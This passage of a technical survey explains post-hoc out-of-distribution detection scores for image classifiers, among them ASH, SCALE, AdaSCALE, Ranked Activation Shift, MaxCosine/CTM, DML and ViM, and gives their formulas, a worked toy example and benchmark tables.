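ASH (activation shaping) selects activations separately for each image, whereas DICE selects weights once, using the training images. ASH sets the smallest penultimate activations to zero, adjusts the rest and computes the energy score from the new logits. SCALE keeps every activation and multiplies them all by the same factor, which varies from image to image. Neither method needs statistics from the training data, but both have a percentile to tune.

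### The formulas

Let t be the p-th percentile of one image's activations. Djurisic and colleagues set every activation below t to zero and treat the others in one of three ways:

| Variant | New value of each remaining activation z_i | p on an ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-P (prune) | z_i | 60 |
| ASH-B (binarize) | s / n | 65 |
| ASH-S (scale) | z_i exp(r) | 90 |

Here s is the sum of all the activations before pruning, n is the number that remain, and

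r = s / (sum of the remaining activations)

ASH-B preserves the total activation but removes all differences between the activations that remain.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, proposed SCALE, which computes r in the same way but then applies it to the unpruned activations:

z̄_i = z_i exp(r) for every i

SCALE = log Σ_k exp(w_k · z̄ + b_k)

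If no activation is negative, r is at least 1, so SCALE multiplies the activations by at least e, or about 2.72. This spreads the logits far enough apart that the energy almost equals the maximum logit. Ignoring the biases, the SCALE score is therefore approximately exp(r) times the original maximum logit. The ratio r is high when the largest activations make up a small share of the total, so SCALE raises the score more for images whose activation is spread over many features.

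Multiplying all activations by one positive number also preserves the order of the logits, at least when the biases are zero. On ResNet-50, ID accuracy stayed at 76.18% with SCALE and fell to 75.51% with ASH-S. The loss with ASH-S is avoidable, as it is with ReAct and DICE.

### A and B

Keeping the top quarter leaves one of the four activations. A's activations sum to 6 and the largest is 4, while B's sum to 9 and the largest is 6. Both therefore have r = 1.5 and a factor of exp(1.5) = 4.48.

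| | Energy of A (ID) | Energy of B (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-P | 4.04 | 3.09 |
| ASH-B | 6.00 | 4.52 |
| ASH-S | 17.93 | 13.45 |
| SCALE | 17.93 | 17.93 |

All three ASH variants rank the inputs correctly. Pruning removes B's first activation, which contributed 1 of the 4 units in B's largest logit. SCALE multiplies two identical sets of logits by the same factor, so the two inputs stay tied.

The tie depends on the equal ratios. B's fourth activation and its weight can change together so that the original logits stay at (4, 1, 1):

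| Features | Weight from feature 4 to class 1 | r | Maximum logit, ASH-S | Maximum logit, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 1, 1, 0) | any | 1.5 | 17.93 | 17.93 |
| (1, 1, 1, 12) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 10.47 | 13.96 |
| (1, 1, 1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 22.17 | 29.56 |

SCALE detects the OOD input with one extreme activation, the pattern that ReAct also relies on. It fails badly on the OOD input with a moderate activation and a large weight, although DICE detects that input.

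### Results on ImageNet

ASH and then SCALE set new records when they appeared. These are the FPR95 results for a ResNet-50 on the four-dataset suite:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| DICE + ReAct | 18.64 | 25.45 | 36.86 | 28.07 | 27.25 | 93.40 |
| ASH-P | 44.57 | 52.88 | 61.79 | 42.06 | 50.32 | 89.04 |
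| ASH-B | 14.21 | 22.08 | 33.45 | 21.17 | 22.73 | 95.06 |
| ASH-S | 11.49 | 27.98 | 39.78 | 11.93 | 22.80 | 95.12 |
| SCALE | 9.50 | 23.27 | 34.51 | 12.93 | 20.05 | 95.71 |

SCALE had the best average, but ASH-S did better on Textures and ASH-B did better on SUN and Places. On the OpenOOD test sets, SCALE beat ASH-S mainly on near-OOD images, with an AUROC of 81.36% versus 79.63%. On far-OOD images the two were almost equal, at 96.53% and 96.47%.

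The best ASH variant depends on the network. On VGG-16, ASH-B lowered average FPR95 from 54.33% to 32.20%, while ASH-S with its usual setting lowered it only to 52.09%. On MobileNet-v2, DICE with ReAct beat all three ASH variants.

Djurisic and colleagues also tested which parts of ASH matter. Replacing exp(r) with r in ASH-S raised average FPR95 from 22.80% to 36.72%. Computing one threshold from the training data, instead of one per image, raised it to 54.74%, so the per-image threshold is essential. The exact sizes of the remaining activations matter less. Even replacing them with random values between 0 and 10 gave an FPR95 of 45.37%, still better than plain energy.

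### Does pruning hurt?

Xu, Chen and colleagues argue that ASH's improvement in detection comes entirely from scaling and that pruning makes detection worse. They apply the ReAct paper's model of ID activations to both ID and OOD images, and assume that the mean divided by the standard deviation, μ/σ, is higher for ID images. Under these assumptions, for a suitable range of percentiles, the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total on ID images than on OOD images.

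With p = 85, and with μ/σ set to 1 for ID and 0.5 for OOD images as an illustration, the model gives:

| | Share of total in the top 15% | Share removed by pruning | r | exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 35.4% | 64.6% | 2.83 | 16.9 |
| OOD | 44.2% | 55.8% | 2.26 | 9.6 |

Pruning removes more of the ID activation, which should bring the ID and OOD energies closer. Scaling multiplies the ID activations by a larger factor and moves the energies apart. In the paper's ImageNet experiment, AUROC rose with p up to about 85 with scaling alone and fell with pruning alone, while ASH was in between.

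The ASH-P result in the table above fits this account less well, because ASH-P only prunes and still lowers FPR95 by eight points relative to energy. The model counts total activation and ignores the weights, so it can't show whether the small activations contain evidence for a class or mostly noise.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked the assumption about μ/σ on four standard OpenOOD combinations of network and training set and found that it held for only one. SCALE still beat energy on three of the four, so scaling can help even where the theory doesn't apply. On the fourth, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, SCALE raised FPR95 from 48.24% to 71.77%.

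Pruning can also make detection much worse. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) reports results for RegNet-Y-16, another convolutional network, on far-OOD images. ASH raised FPR95 from 32.47% to 59.65%, while SCALE left it almost unchanged at 32.16%.

### AdaSCALE: a percentile for each image

SCALE computes r from the same percentile for every image. AdaSCALE uses a higher percentile, and so a larger r, for images that seem to be ID. To estimate this, it measures how much an image's largest activations change when a few pixel values change:

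1. Select the 5% of pixel values that least affect the predicted class's logit, shift each by 0.5 in the direction of its gradient, and run the network again.
2. Add up the absolute changes in the top 1% of activations. Call the sum D. It tends to be larger for OOD images.
3. Compute 10D + C, where C is the sum of the top 5% of activations after the shift, with negative values set to zero.
4. Find F, the share of held-out ID images whose value is no higher than this one.
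5. Set the percentile to p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min).

C tends to be higher for ID images, so it partly counteracts D. Regmi includes it to stop a misleading D from producing an extreme factor. Adding C lowered the average FPR95 across eight ImageNet networks from 68.90% to 61.17% on near-OOD images and from 42.63% to 30.11% on far-OOD images.

One version, AdaSCALE-A, multiplies the activations by exp(r). The other, AdaSCALE-L, multiplies the logits by r².

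The small example has no pixels, but it can show the effect of different percentiles. If A keeps its top quarter and B its top half, B's ratio drops to 9/7 and its maximum logit under AdaSCALE-A drops to 14.47, below A's 17.93. AdaSCALE-A breaks the tie this way only if B's activations are less stable than A's.

| Average FPR95 | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Eight networks, near | Eight networks, far |
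|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 67.76 | 21.44 | 76.71 | 50.56 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 58.98 | 17.84 | 61.17 | 30.11 |

These averages include ImageNet-O among the near-OOD sets and Places among the far-OOD sets, so they aren't comparable with the OpenOOD results above. Regmi tuned p_min and p_max for each network, but fixing p_min at 60 reduced performance only slightly. Ten ID images were enough to compute F. AdaSCALE's main drawback is that it took 2.91 times as long as SCALE. Choosing the pixels at random avoids computing the gradient and reduces this to 1.56 times, with similar detection results.

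AdaSCALE is less dominant on small images. *Catalyst* (2026) proposes a rival scaling method and reports that, combined with ReAct, the method has an FPR95 of 39.46% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.42% for AdaSCALE-A.

### When activations can be negative

The formula for r assumes that no activation is negative. This holds for ResNet-50 but not for the many newer networks without a ReLU before the last layer. Of ten highly accurate ImageNet classifiers that Guglielmo and Masana list, only two have penultimate activations that are never negative.

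Without that guarantee, positive and negative activations cancel in the numerator of r. For example, the features (4, 1, −2, −2) sum to 1, so keeping the top quarter gives r = 1/4 and a factor of 1.28, compared with 4.48 for A. With (4, 1, −4, −3), the sum is −2, r is −0.5 and the factor is 0.61, which shrinks the activations instead of enlarging them. An ID image can therefore get a low score because it has strong negative features, even if they are normal for its class.

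ASH has a second problem on these networks. It removes the lowest values, not those closest to zero, so it removes strongly negative activations first, even when they are evidence for a class.

Guglielmo and Masana measured the consequences on four ImageNet classifiers whose penultimate activations can be negative. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several design features borrowed from transformers. The table gives average AUROC on the OpenOOD test sets:

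| Classifier | Energy | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 63.24 | 56.18 | 59.05 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.36 | 31.68 | 32.59 | 60.10 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 59.36 | 16.89 | 26.86 | 65.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 22.32 | 22.68 | 68.64 |

On the last three networks, ASH usually scored OOD images higher than ID images. ASH-P doesn't use r, yet it fails as badly as ASH-S, so much of ASH's failure must come from pruning. SCALE did worse than energy on three classifiers but better on ConvNeXt-Base. The ConvNeXt-Tiny figures for ASH are uncertain because the paper's supplement gives an AUROC of 70.86% for ASH on the same network.

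LTS, a variant of SCALE, sets negative activations to zero before computing r and applies the resulting factor to the logits. In Regmi's tests on far-OOD images, LTS had a lower FPR95 than SCALE on ViT-B/16 (64.37% vs. 88.36%), but only slightly lower on Swin-B, another transformer (85.84% vs. 86.59%).

### Ranked Activation Shift

Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) replaces activations with values from a reference profile instead of using the ratio. Guglielmo and Masana build this profile, m, by sorting the activations of each ID image by size and averaging the sorted lists. For a new image, RAS replaces the largest activation with the largest value in m, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, keeping each new value in the position of the activation it replaces. It then computes the energy score from the modified vector.

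After this step, every image has the same set of activation values, and images differ only in which feature has which value. The L1 and L2 norms of the features are therefore the same for all images. The method has no percentile or other setting to tune, and it works the same way whether activations are positive or negative.

In the small example, all three training vectors sort to (4, 1, 1, 0), so this is the profile. A doesn't change, so its energy stays at 4.09. B's fourth activation falls from 6 to 4, and its three equal activations become 1, 1 and 0 in an order that depends on how ties are broken. B's energy is then 3.17 or 2.55, both below A's, so the ranking is correct. On the variant (1, 1, 1, 3) with a weight of 1, RAS raises the fourth activation from 3 to 4, and the OOD input's energy equals or exceeds A's.

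The experiments used the OpenOOD test sets for each training set, including near- and far-OOD images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives average FPR95 and then average AUROC:

| Training set and network | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | AdaSCALE-A | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.24 / 90.00 | 51.12 / 89.31 | 71.77 / 85.18 | 65.91 / 86.70 | 40.16 / 90.24 |
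| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.26 / 80.15 | 54.93 / 80.52 | 54.60 / 81.29 | 54.04 / 81.58 | 52.31 / 82.09 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 45.01 / 87.51 | 42.10 / 88.13 | 38.89 / 90.29 | 36.45 / 90.82 | 36.70 / 89.51 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.46 / 84.03 | 42.46 / 87.15 | 34.02 / 90.42 | 29.95 / 91.62 | 40.92 / 86.55 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 72.29 / 76.76 | 49.01 / 84.27 | 79.70 / 59.05 | 50.40 / 84.62 | 46.87 / 83.78 |
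| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 83.03 / 69.36 | 69.45 / 77.87 | 84.32 / 60.10 | 50.71 / 84.32 | 46.28 / 83.31 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Base | 93.29 / 59.36 | 64.06 / 80.85 | 76.53 / 65.22 | 47.18 / 85.79 | 45.29 / 84.86 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 88.48 / 72.35 | 66.15 / 79.12 | 89.52 / 68.64 | 56.73 / 82.43 | 55.19 / 81.48 |

RAS improved on energy in every row, although the older methods had an advantage because their settings were tuned on held-out OOD images. By FPR95, RAS was the best single-pass method everywhere except on the ImageNet ResNet-50, as claimed. The claim doesn't hold for AUROC, because ASH-S and SCALE also beat RAS on ImageNet-200, and ReAct beat it on EfficientNet-B0. AdaSCALE usually had a slightly higher AUROC than RAS but needed additional passes through the network. RAS took 6% longer to run than the energy score and lowered the ResNet-50's ID accuracy only from 76.17% to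 76.04%.

To find out why RAS works, Guglielmo and Masana tested its downward and upward changes to activations separately. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, average AUROC improved by 2.01 points with only the downward changes, 2.17 with only the upward changes, and 2.86 with both. ReAct's explanation, that OOD images have some activations that are too high, accounts for only part of this improvement. On CIFAR-10, the downward changes alone improved AUROC by 1.53 points, but both together improved it by only 0.20.

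The main effect is a narrower spread of scores. On the ResNet-50, the gap between the average ID and OOD energies shrank from 4.85 to 4.39. But the standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD images, which more than made up for the smaller gap.

Using a separate profile for each predicted class lowered AUROC on OpenImage-O from 91.73% to 88.92%. RAS also did little for the hardest OOD images. On SSB-hard with a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 71.00%, compared with 72.08% for plain energy and 77.24% for SCALE.

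## MaxCos: the angle between features and classes

RAS gives every image the same feature norm, so only the arrangement of the activations matters. MaxCos also removes the effect of the norm, in a simpler way. It measures the angle between the penultimate features z and the nearest class direction c_k:

MaxCos = max_k (c_k · z) / (‖c_k‖ ‖z‖)

The score is the cosine of the angle between z and the nearest class direction, so it equals 1 when z points exactly along that direction and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The norms in the formula are L2 norms.

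MaxCos has two forms, which differ in the choice of c_k. *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Xiang, 2023) uses the classifier's weight vectors w_k and calls the score MaxCosine. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses the mean training features of each class, μ_k, and calls the score Class Typical Matching (CTM). MaxCosine needs only the classifier, while CTM also needs one pass through labelled training images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, however, use "CTM" for the form with weights.

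### Splitting a logit

Writing the dot product in terms of the angle splits each logit into parts:

ℓ_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖z‖ × cos(w_k, z) + b_k

The feature norm ‖z‖ is the same for every class, so the choice of class depends mostly on the cosines. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the weight norm and bias, though fixed for each class, can still cause errors, because an OOD image assigned to a class with a long weight vector or a large bias gets a higher maximum logit.

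Zhang and Xiang leave out the biases and treat all weight norms as equal, which they say is nearly true once training has converged. If the maximum logit is positive, then

log ℓ_max = log MaxCosine + log ‖z‖ + constant

The maximum logit therefore gives the angle and the feature norm equal weight, whether or not both are useful.

The split also shows how a change in appearance can lower a logit without making the class less recognizable. If blurring or zooming halves every feature of input A, its logits fall from (4, 1, 1) to (2, 0.5, 0.5) and its energy from 4.09 to 2.37, but its cosines don't change. Something like this may have happened to the zoomed-in ostrich, which the classifier still recognized. The drawback is that MaxCos gives the same score to an input with features (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0), even though the network barely responds to it and its energy is only 1.31.

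### A and B

Both forms of MaxCos rank the example inputs correctly:

| | L2 norm of z | MaxCosine (weights) | CTM (class means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 4.24 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| B (OOD) | 6.24 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

The weight vector of class 1 has a norm of 1.118, so A's cosine with it is 4 / (1.118 × 4.243) = 0.84. B has the same logit but a longer feature vector, which lowers its cosine to 4 / (1.118 × 6.245) = 0.57. If class means replace the weight vectors, A scores 1 because it is the mean of class 1. B's dot product with each of the three means is 6, so its score is 6 / (4.243 × 6.245) = 0.23.

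The two forms give opposite rankings for A and the variant of B with features (1, 1, 1, 3) when the weight from the fourth feature to class 1 is 1. This larger weight tilts w1 toward a feature that was inactive in training. MaxCosine then gives A 0.67 and the OOD input 0.82, which is the wrong order. CTM gives them 1.00 and 0.41, because the class means are zero in the fourth feature whatever its weight.

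MaxCosine and CTM also detect the input (4, 4, 4, 0), which DICE ranks above A. They give it 0.58 and 0.82 respectively. But an ID image that resembles two known classes also scores lower, because its features don't align closely with either class. The features (4, 4, 1, 0) get 0.70 and 0.86, so a dog of uncertain breed can score too low, as it does with MSP.

### The original version changed the training

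Scoring images by their largest cosine comes from a method that isn't post-hoc. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) replaced the last layer of a network with one that outputs s × cos(w_k, z), then trained the network as usual. The scale s is necessary because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Without it, a CIFAR-100 network could give the correct class a probability of at most 7%, even with a cosine of 1 for that class and −1 for the other 99. The network predicts s from each image's features, but the OOD score is the largest cosine before it is multiplied by s.

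The new layer lowered ID accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 points, so Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping an ordinary network for classification if the loss matters. The cosine accounted for only part of the improvement in their ablation. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with the shrunken ImageNet photographs that made early tests too easy, MSP had an AUROC of 76.59%. Adding a predicted scale to the ordinary logits raised this to 88.70%. Using cosines as well gave 91.30%, and also turning off weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in the last layer gave 95.84%. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary logits with a predicted scale were slightly better than the cosines until weight decay was turned off.

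Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, tried the method on harder OOD images. They trained a ResNet-50 on 20 dog breeds and tested it on five others. With ImageNet pretraining, the cosine score had an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 88.7% for MSP. Some of the five breeds are also in ImageNet, an overlap they left in deliberately, so the pretrained network had already been trained on them. Training from scratch removes this advantage, and the AUROC was then 68.8% for the cosine score and 61.1% for MSP. With 46 known and 47 unknown kinds of food, the cosine score led MSP by only about one point when the network was pretrained.

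### MaxCosine and DML

Zhang and Xiang applied the cosine to ordinary classifiers. They compared it with the L2 feature norm alone, which they call MaxNorm, on three Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. The networks differ in their training loss. Focal loss gives more weight to images that the network finds hard, and center loss, which they added to cross-entropy, pulls the features of each class toward their mean. The table gives average AUROC over six OOD datasets:

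| Score | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Center loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.21 | 82.06 | 74.92 |
| Maximum logit | 80.96 | 80.18 | 78.98 |
| MaxCosine | 81.78 | 81.52 | 78.96 |
| MaxNorm | 56.93 | 43.85 | 64.88 |
| DML | 82.34 | 83.14 | 80.34 |

The norm is a poor score on all three networks and worse than chance on one. Zhang and Xiang conclude that it makes the maximum logit a worse score. The table supports this only weakly, since removing the norm improved AUROC by 0.8 and 1.3 points on the first two networks and made a negligible difference on the third. On the focal-loss network, MSP beat both the maximum logit and MaxCosine.

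Their post-hoc method, Decoupling MaxLogit (DML), keeps the norm but lets its influence vary:

DML = λ × MaxCosine + MaxNorm

Before adding the two scores, DML divides each by its sum over ID images, which puts them on a common scale. Zhang and Xiang choose λ using Gaussian noise as a substitute for OOD images. In the small example, with the three training vectors as the ID images, DML ranks A above B only if λ is greater than about 1.6, because at smaller values B's long feature vector outweighs its poor angle.

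DML had the best AUROC on all three networks, including the one where the norm was worse than chance. This is possible because a score that is useless by itself can still help separate images whose cosines are similar. But the improvement did not extend to FPR95, which on the cross-entropy network averaged 73.98% with DML and 73.09% with the maximum logit. Most of the harm came from one set of cropped scene photographs, on which DML raised FPR95 from 42.50% to 60.28%.

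On ImageNet, Zhang and Xiang trained their own ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and tested it on the four-dataset suite. The last three rows of the table use retrained networks, so they don't show what a post-hoc score can do:

| Score | Network | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | ordinary | 68.77 | 81.81 |
| Maximum logit | ordinary | 61.16 | 86.60 |
| Energy | ordinary | 58.70 | 87.07 |
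| DML | ordinary | 54.74 | 87.28 |
| GradNorm | ordinary | 40.70 | 87.63 |
| MaxCosine | cosine layer, focal loss | 43.33 | 91.10 |
| MaxNorm | cosine layer, center loss | 30.46 | 92.35 |
| DML+ | both retrained networks | 29.79 | 93.16 |

DML improved on the maximum logit by about six points of FPR95 but was 14 points worse than GradNorm, which depends heavily on the feature norm. The comparison with other post-hoc scores is less informative, because Zhang and Xiang report an average FPR95 of 90.57% for ReAct on this network, while the original ReAct experiments reported 31.43% on a ResNet-50. Either ReAct's activation cap was wrong or the network is unusual.

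### DML+ and the effect of retraining

DML+ uses the same sum as DML but takes the cosine and the norm from different networks. Both networks have a cosine output layer, as in the method of Techapanurak and colleagues, but with s fixed at 40. The cosine network is trained with focal loss and the norm network with center loss. DML+ doubles the training compute and needs both networks at test time. Combining any two networks tends to help, but this explains only part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, averaging the logits of two ordinary networks gave an AUROC of 91.63%, while DML+ reached 97.09%.

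Retraining also changed which part of the logit was more useful. On CIFAR-100, the cosine layer with focal loss gave an AUROC of 90.90% for MaxCosine and 69.85% for the norm. With center loss, the norm did better, at 89.85% compared with 77.40% for MaxCosine. Zhang and Xiang suggest that an ordinary network can lower its loss by lengthening the features of easy images and neglecting the hard ones, so that norms vary widely among ID images. A cosine layer prevents this because the length of z no longer affects the cosines. Center loss makes the features of each class more compact.

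### Class means instead of weights

Using class means usually works better than using weights. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two on four ordinary networks. The table gives average AUROC:

| Network and training set | Unmodified classifier | Cosine with weights | Cosine with class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.29 | 92.49 | 92.49 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.39 | 79.77 | 86.95 |
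| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 94.62 | 94.40 | 96.40 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 80.28 | 75.01 | 89.11 |

On the last network, switching to cosines with the weights lowered detection performance by five points, while using class means raised it by almost nine. The benefit there comes from the choice of direction rather than from discarding the norm. Classifying with class means lowered that network's accuracy from 75.08% to 71.66%, but this loss is avoidable, as it is with ReAct.

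On the two DenseNets, CTM had an average FPR95 of 18.23% for CIFAR-10 and 41.76% for CIFAR-100, compared with 26.55% and 68.45% for energy. CTM also beat DICE on both. A score based on the nearest training images, for which Nguyen and colleagues used the best of six settings, was slightly better than CTM on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

CTM's average FPR95 was 38.89% with an ImageNet ResNet-50 on the four-dataset suite, about 15 points below the nearest-neighbour score and 20 below energy. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare CTM with ReAct or DICE, although both had already improved on the same energy baseline by more than CTM did.

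CTM is much better on textures than on scenes. These are FPR95 results for an ImageNet MobileNet-v2:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 55.39 | 54.07 | 57.36 | 49.96 | 54.20 | 85.81 |
| Energy | 59.50 | 62.65 | 69.37 | 58.05 | 62.39 | 84.91 |
| CTM | 46.66 | 71.28 | 78.86 | 14.49 | 52.82 | 84.39 |

CTM has the lowest average FPR95 only because of Textures and iNaturalist, and its average AUROC is the lowest of the three. The CIFAR networks show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, CTM lowered FPR95 on Textures from energy's 56.12% to 17.62% but raised it on Places from 39.40% to 55.56%.

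Nguyen and colleagues explain CTM using the same gradient as GradNorm, whose entries are (p_k − 1/K) z_i. If a second input has features z′ and softmax output p′, and u is the uniform distribution, the cosine between the two gradients is

cos(p − u, p′ − u) × cos(z, z′)

Here z′ is a class mean, so a large cosine means that a small change to the weights would affect the losses of the new image and of a typical training image in similar ways. For A and B, with the mean of class 1 as z′, the first factor is 1 because all three inputs have the same softmax output. The cosine is therefore 1.00 for A and 0.23 for B, the same as their CTM scores. The direction of the gradient separates these two inputs, while its length ranks them in the wrong order. This argument explains what a large cosine means, but it doesn't prove that OOD images have small cosines.

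### Does the feature norm help or harm?

GradNorm scores increase with the L1 norm of the features, whereas MaxCos discards the norm. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical case for keeping it. They replace every positive weight in the last layer with +1 and every other weight with −1. Each class's logit is then the sum of the activations with positive weights minus the sum of the rest. If activations are never negative, this logit can't exceed the L1 norm of the features, and it equals the norm when every active feature has a positive weight for that class. They argue that training brings images of known classes close to this condition. The L1 norm would then be the maximum logit of a simplified classifier and would detect OOD images for the same reason that confidence does.

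The argument has the same weakness as confidence, which is often high on OOD images. In the small example, the largest simplified logit is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 for A and 1 − 1 − 1 + 6 = 5 for B. Their L1 norms are 6 and 9, so neither input meets the condition. B, the OOD input, has both the larger logit and the larger norm.

Experiments with artificial labels support a more modest claim, that the L1 norm reflects what the network has learned to tell apart, whatever the classes are. Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the norm separated OOD images from the training images even when the labels were random, but not when every image had the same label. It separated OOD images from new ID images only if the images within a class were related.

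Park and colleagues also found that the norm misses information about inactive features. Their negative-aware norm (NAN) divides the L1 norm by the number of active features:

NAN = (Σ_i |z_i|) / (number of features with z_i > 0)

For a ReLU network, this is the average size of the active features. It is 6/3 = 2 for A and 9/4 = 2.25 for B, so NAN still ranks them wrongly. On a CIFAR-10 network, the division raised average AUROC from 92.40% to 94.90%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it raised AUROC from 57.99% to 92.32% and lowered FPR95 from 95.22% to 31.59%. The L1 norm alone was little better than chance on ImageNet, so nearly all of the useful information came from the number of active features. This ResNet-50 learned its features with a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of images, so the figures may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

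The norm's value as a score varies greatly between networks:

| Network | Norm | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (Park and colleagues) | L1 | 92.40 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, cross-entropy (Zhang and Xiang) | L2 | 56.93 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100, cosine layer and center loss (Zhang and Xiang) | L2 | 89.85 |
| ResNetv2-101, ImageNet (Huang and colleagues) | L1 | 74.65 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, contrastive loss (Park and colleagues) | L1 | 57.99 |
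| ResNet-50, ImageNet, cosine layer and center loss (Zhang and Xiang) | L2 | 92.35 |

Some of this variation comes from the choice of norm and OOD datasets, but the two Wide ResNets differ only in their training. The choice of layer also matters. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023) found in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the norm of an earlier block's output can indicate OOD inputs better than the norm of the last block's output.

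Müller and Hein (2025) provide the strongest evidence against relying on the norm in *Mahalanobis++*, which tests a wider range of ImageNet networks. They found that natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often have a larger L2 feature norm than ID images, while simple synthetic images tend to have a smaller one, so no single rule about the norm can catch both. They attribute the opposite finding by Park and colleagues mostly to simple networks and very long training.

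Müller and Hein also showed how much the norm can distort a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the class means. On a Swin transformer, they rescaled the features of NINCO images without changing their direction. Doubling the features made the detector reject every image, and halving them made it accept every image. Scaling all feature vectors to length 1 before computing the distance improved FPR95 on 41 of 44 networks and lowered the average from 42.5% to 34.9%. They report that this version also beat cosine similarity in every case they considered, so angles seem to be more useful when the score also accounts for how the training features vary. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) also reports that scaling features to length 1 greatly improved far-OOD detection with a model of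 feature density.

These findings also cast doubt on DML's method for choosing λ. If noise produces short feature vectors and natural OOD images produce long ones, tuning on Gaussian noise will make the norm look useful on a network where it harms detection of natural images. Without realistic OOD images to check this, it is safer to discard the norm for an ordinary pretrained classifier.

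## ViM: combining logits with the feature-space residual

ViM (virtual-logit matching) compares an image's features with the training features of all classes together, whereas MaxCos compares them with one class at a time. Wang and colleagues find the main directions in which training features vary, then measure the length of the residual, the part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside those directions. They subtract a multiple of this length from the energy score to get the ViM score, so an image can score low because its logits are low or because its residual is long.

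### From residual to virtual logit

ViM turns the residual into an extra logit in six steps:

1. Shift the origin of feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and write z′ = z − o. If the class weight vectors are linearly independent, Wz′ equals the usual logits Wz + b, so the bias disappears.
2. Stack the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix X. The eigenvectors of XᵀX with the D largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace. The remaining eigenvectors form the columns of R.
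3. Compute the residual r = RRᵀz′ and its L2 norm ‖r‖.
4. Compute a scale α from training images: α = (sum of their maximum logits) / (sum of their residual norms).
5. Add a virtual logit, ℓ_0 = α‖r‖, to the real ones.
6. Apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits. The probability of the virtual class is the OOD score:

p_0 = exp(ℓ_0) / (exp(ℓ_0) + Σ_k exp(ℓ_k))

The last step is optional. Rearranging the formula gives

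log(1/p_0 − 1) = log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k) − ℓ_0 = energy − α‖r‖

The left side falls as p_0 rises, so ranking images by p_0 is the same as ranking them by energy minus the scaled residual. With the sign chosen so that higher means ID,

ViM = energy − α‖r‖

ViM sets α so that the average virtual logit over the training images equals the average maximum logit. Energy is usually close to the maximum logit, so a typical training image has a ViM score near 0 and a p_0 near 50%. p_0 is therefore not a realistic probability of being OOD, and the detector still needs a threshold set on ID images. α also determines how much the residual counts relative to the logits. If maximum logits average 20, a residual 10% longer than average lowers the score by 2, about as much as a maximum logit 10% below average.

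### A and B

The bias is zero in the small example, so the origin stays where it is. The training features span the first three coordinates, and a three-dimensional principal subspace leaves only the fourth feature outside. No training image has any residual, so the formula for α would divide by zero. Setting α to 1 by hand gives:

| | Energy | Virtual logit | p_0 | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ID) | 4.09 | 0 | 0.016 | 4.09 |
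| B (OOD) | 4.09 | 6 | 0.87 | −1.91 |

A and B have equal energies, so any positive α ranks them correctly. The formula for α works with a one-dimensional subspace, where every training image has a residual of 2.45 and a maximum logit of 4, which gives α = 1.63. With this α, p_0 is 0.48 for A, close to the expected 50%, and above 0.99 for B.

ViM also detects the variant of B with a fourth activation of 3 and a weight of 1, which ReAct misses. But like DICE, it ranks the OOD input (4, 4, 4, 0) above A. That input lies within the three-dimensional subspace, so it has no residual, and its energy is 5.10.

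### Directions that the last layer misses

The directions in which features can change without affecting any logit form the null space of W. An earlier score, NuSA (null space analysis), uses them directly. If n is the part of z′ in the null space,

NuSA = √(‖z′‖² − ‖n‖²) / ‖z′‖

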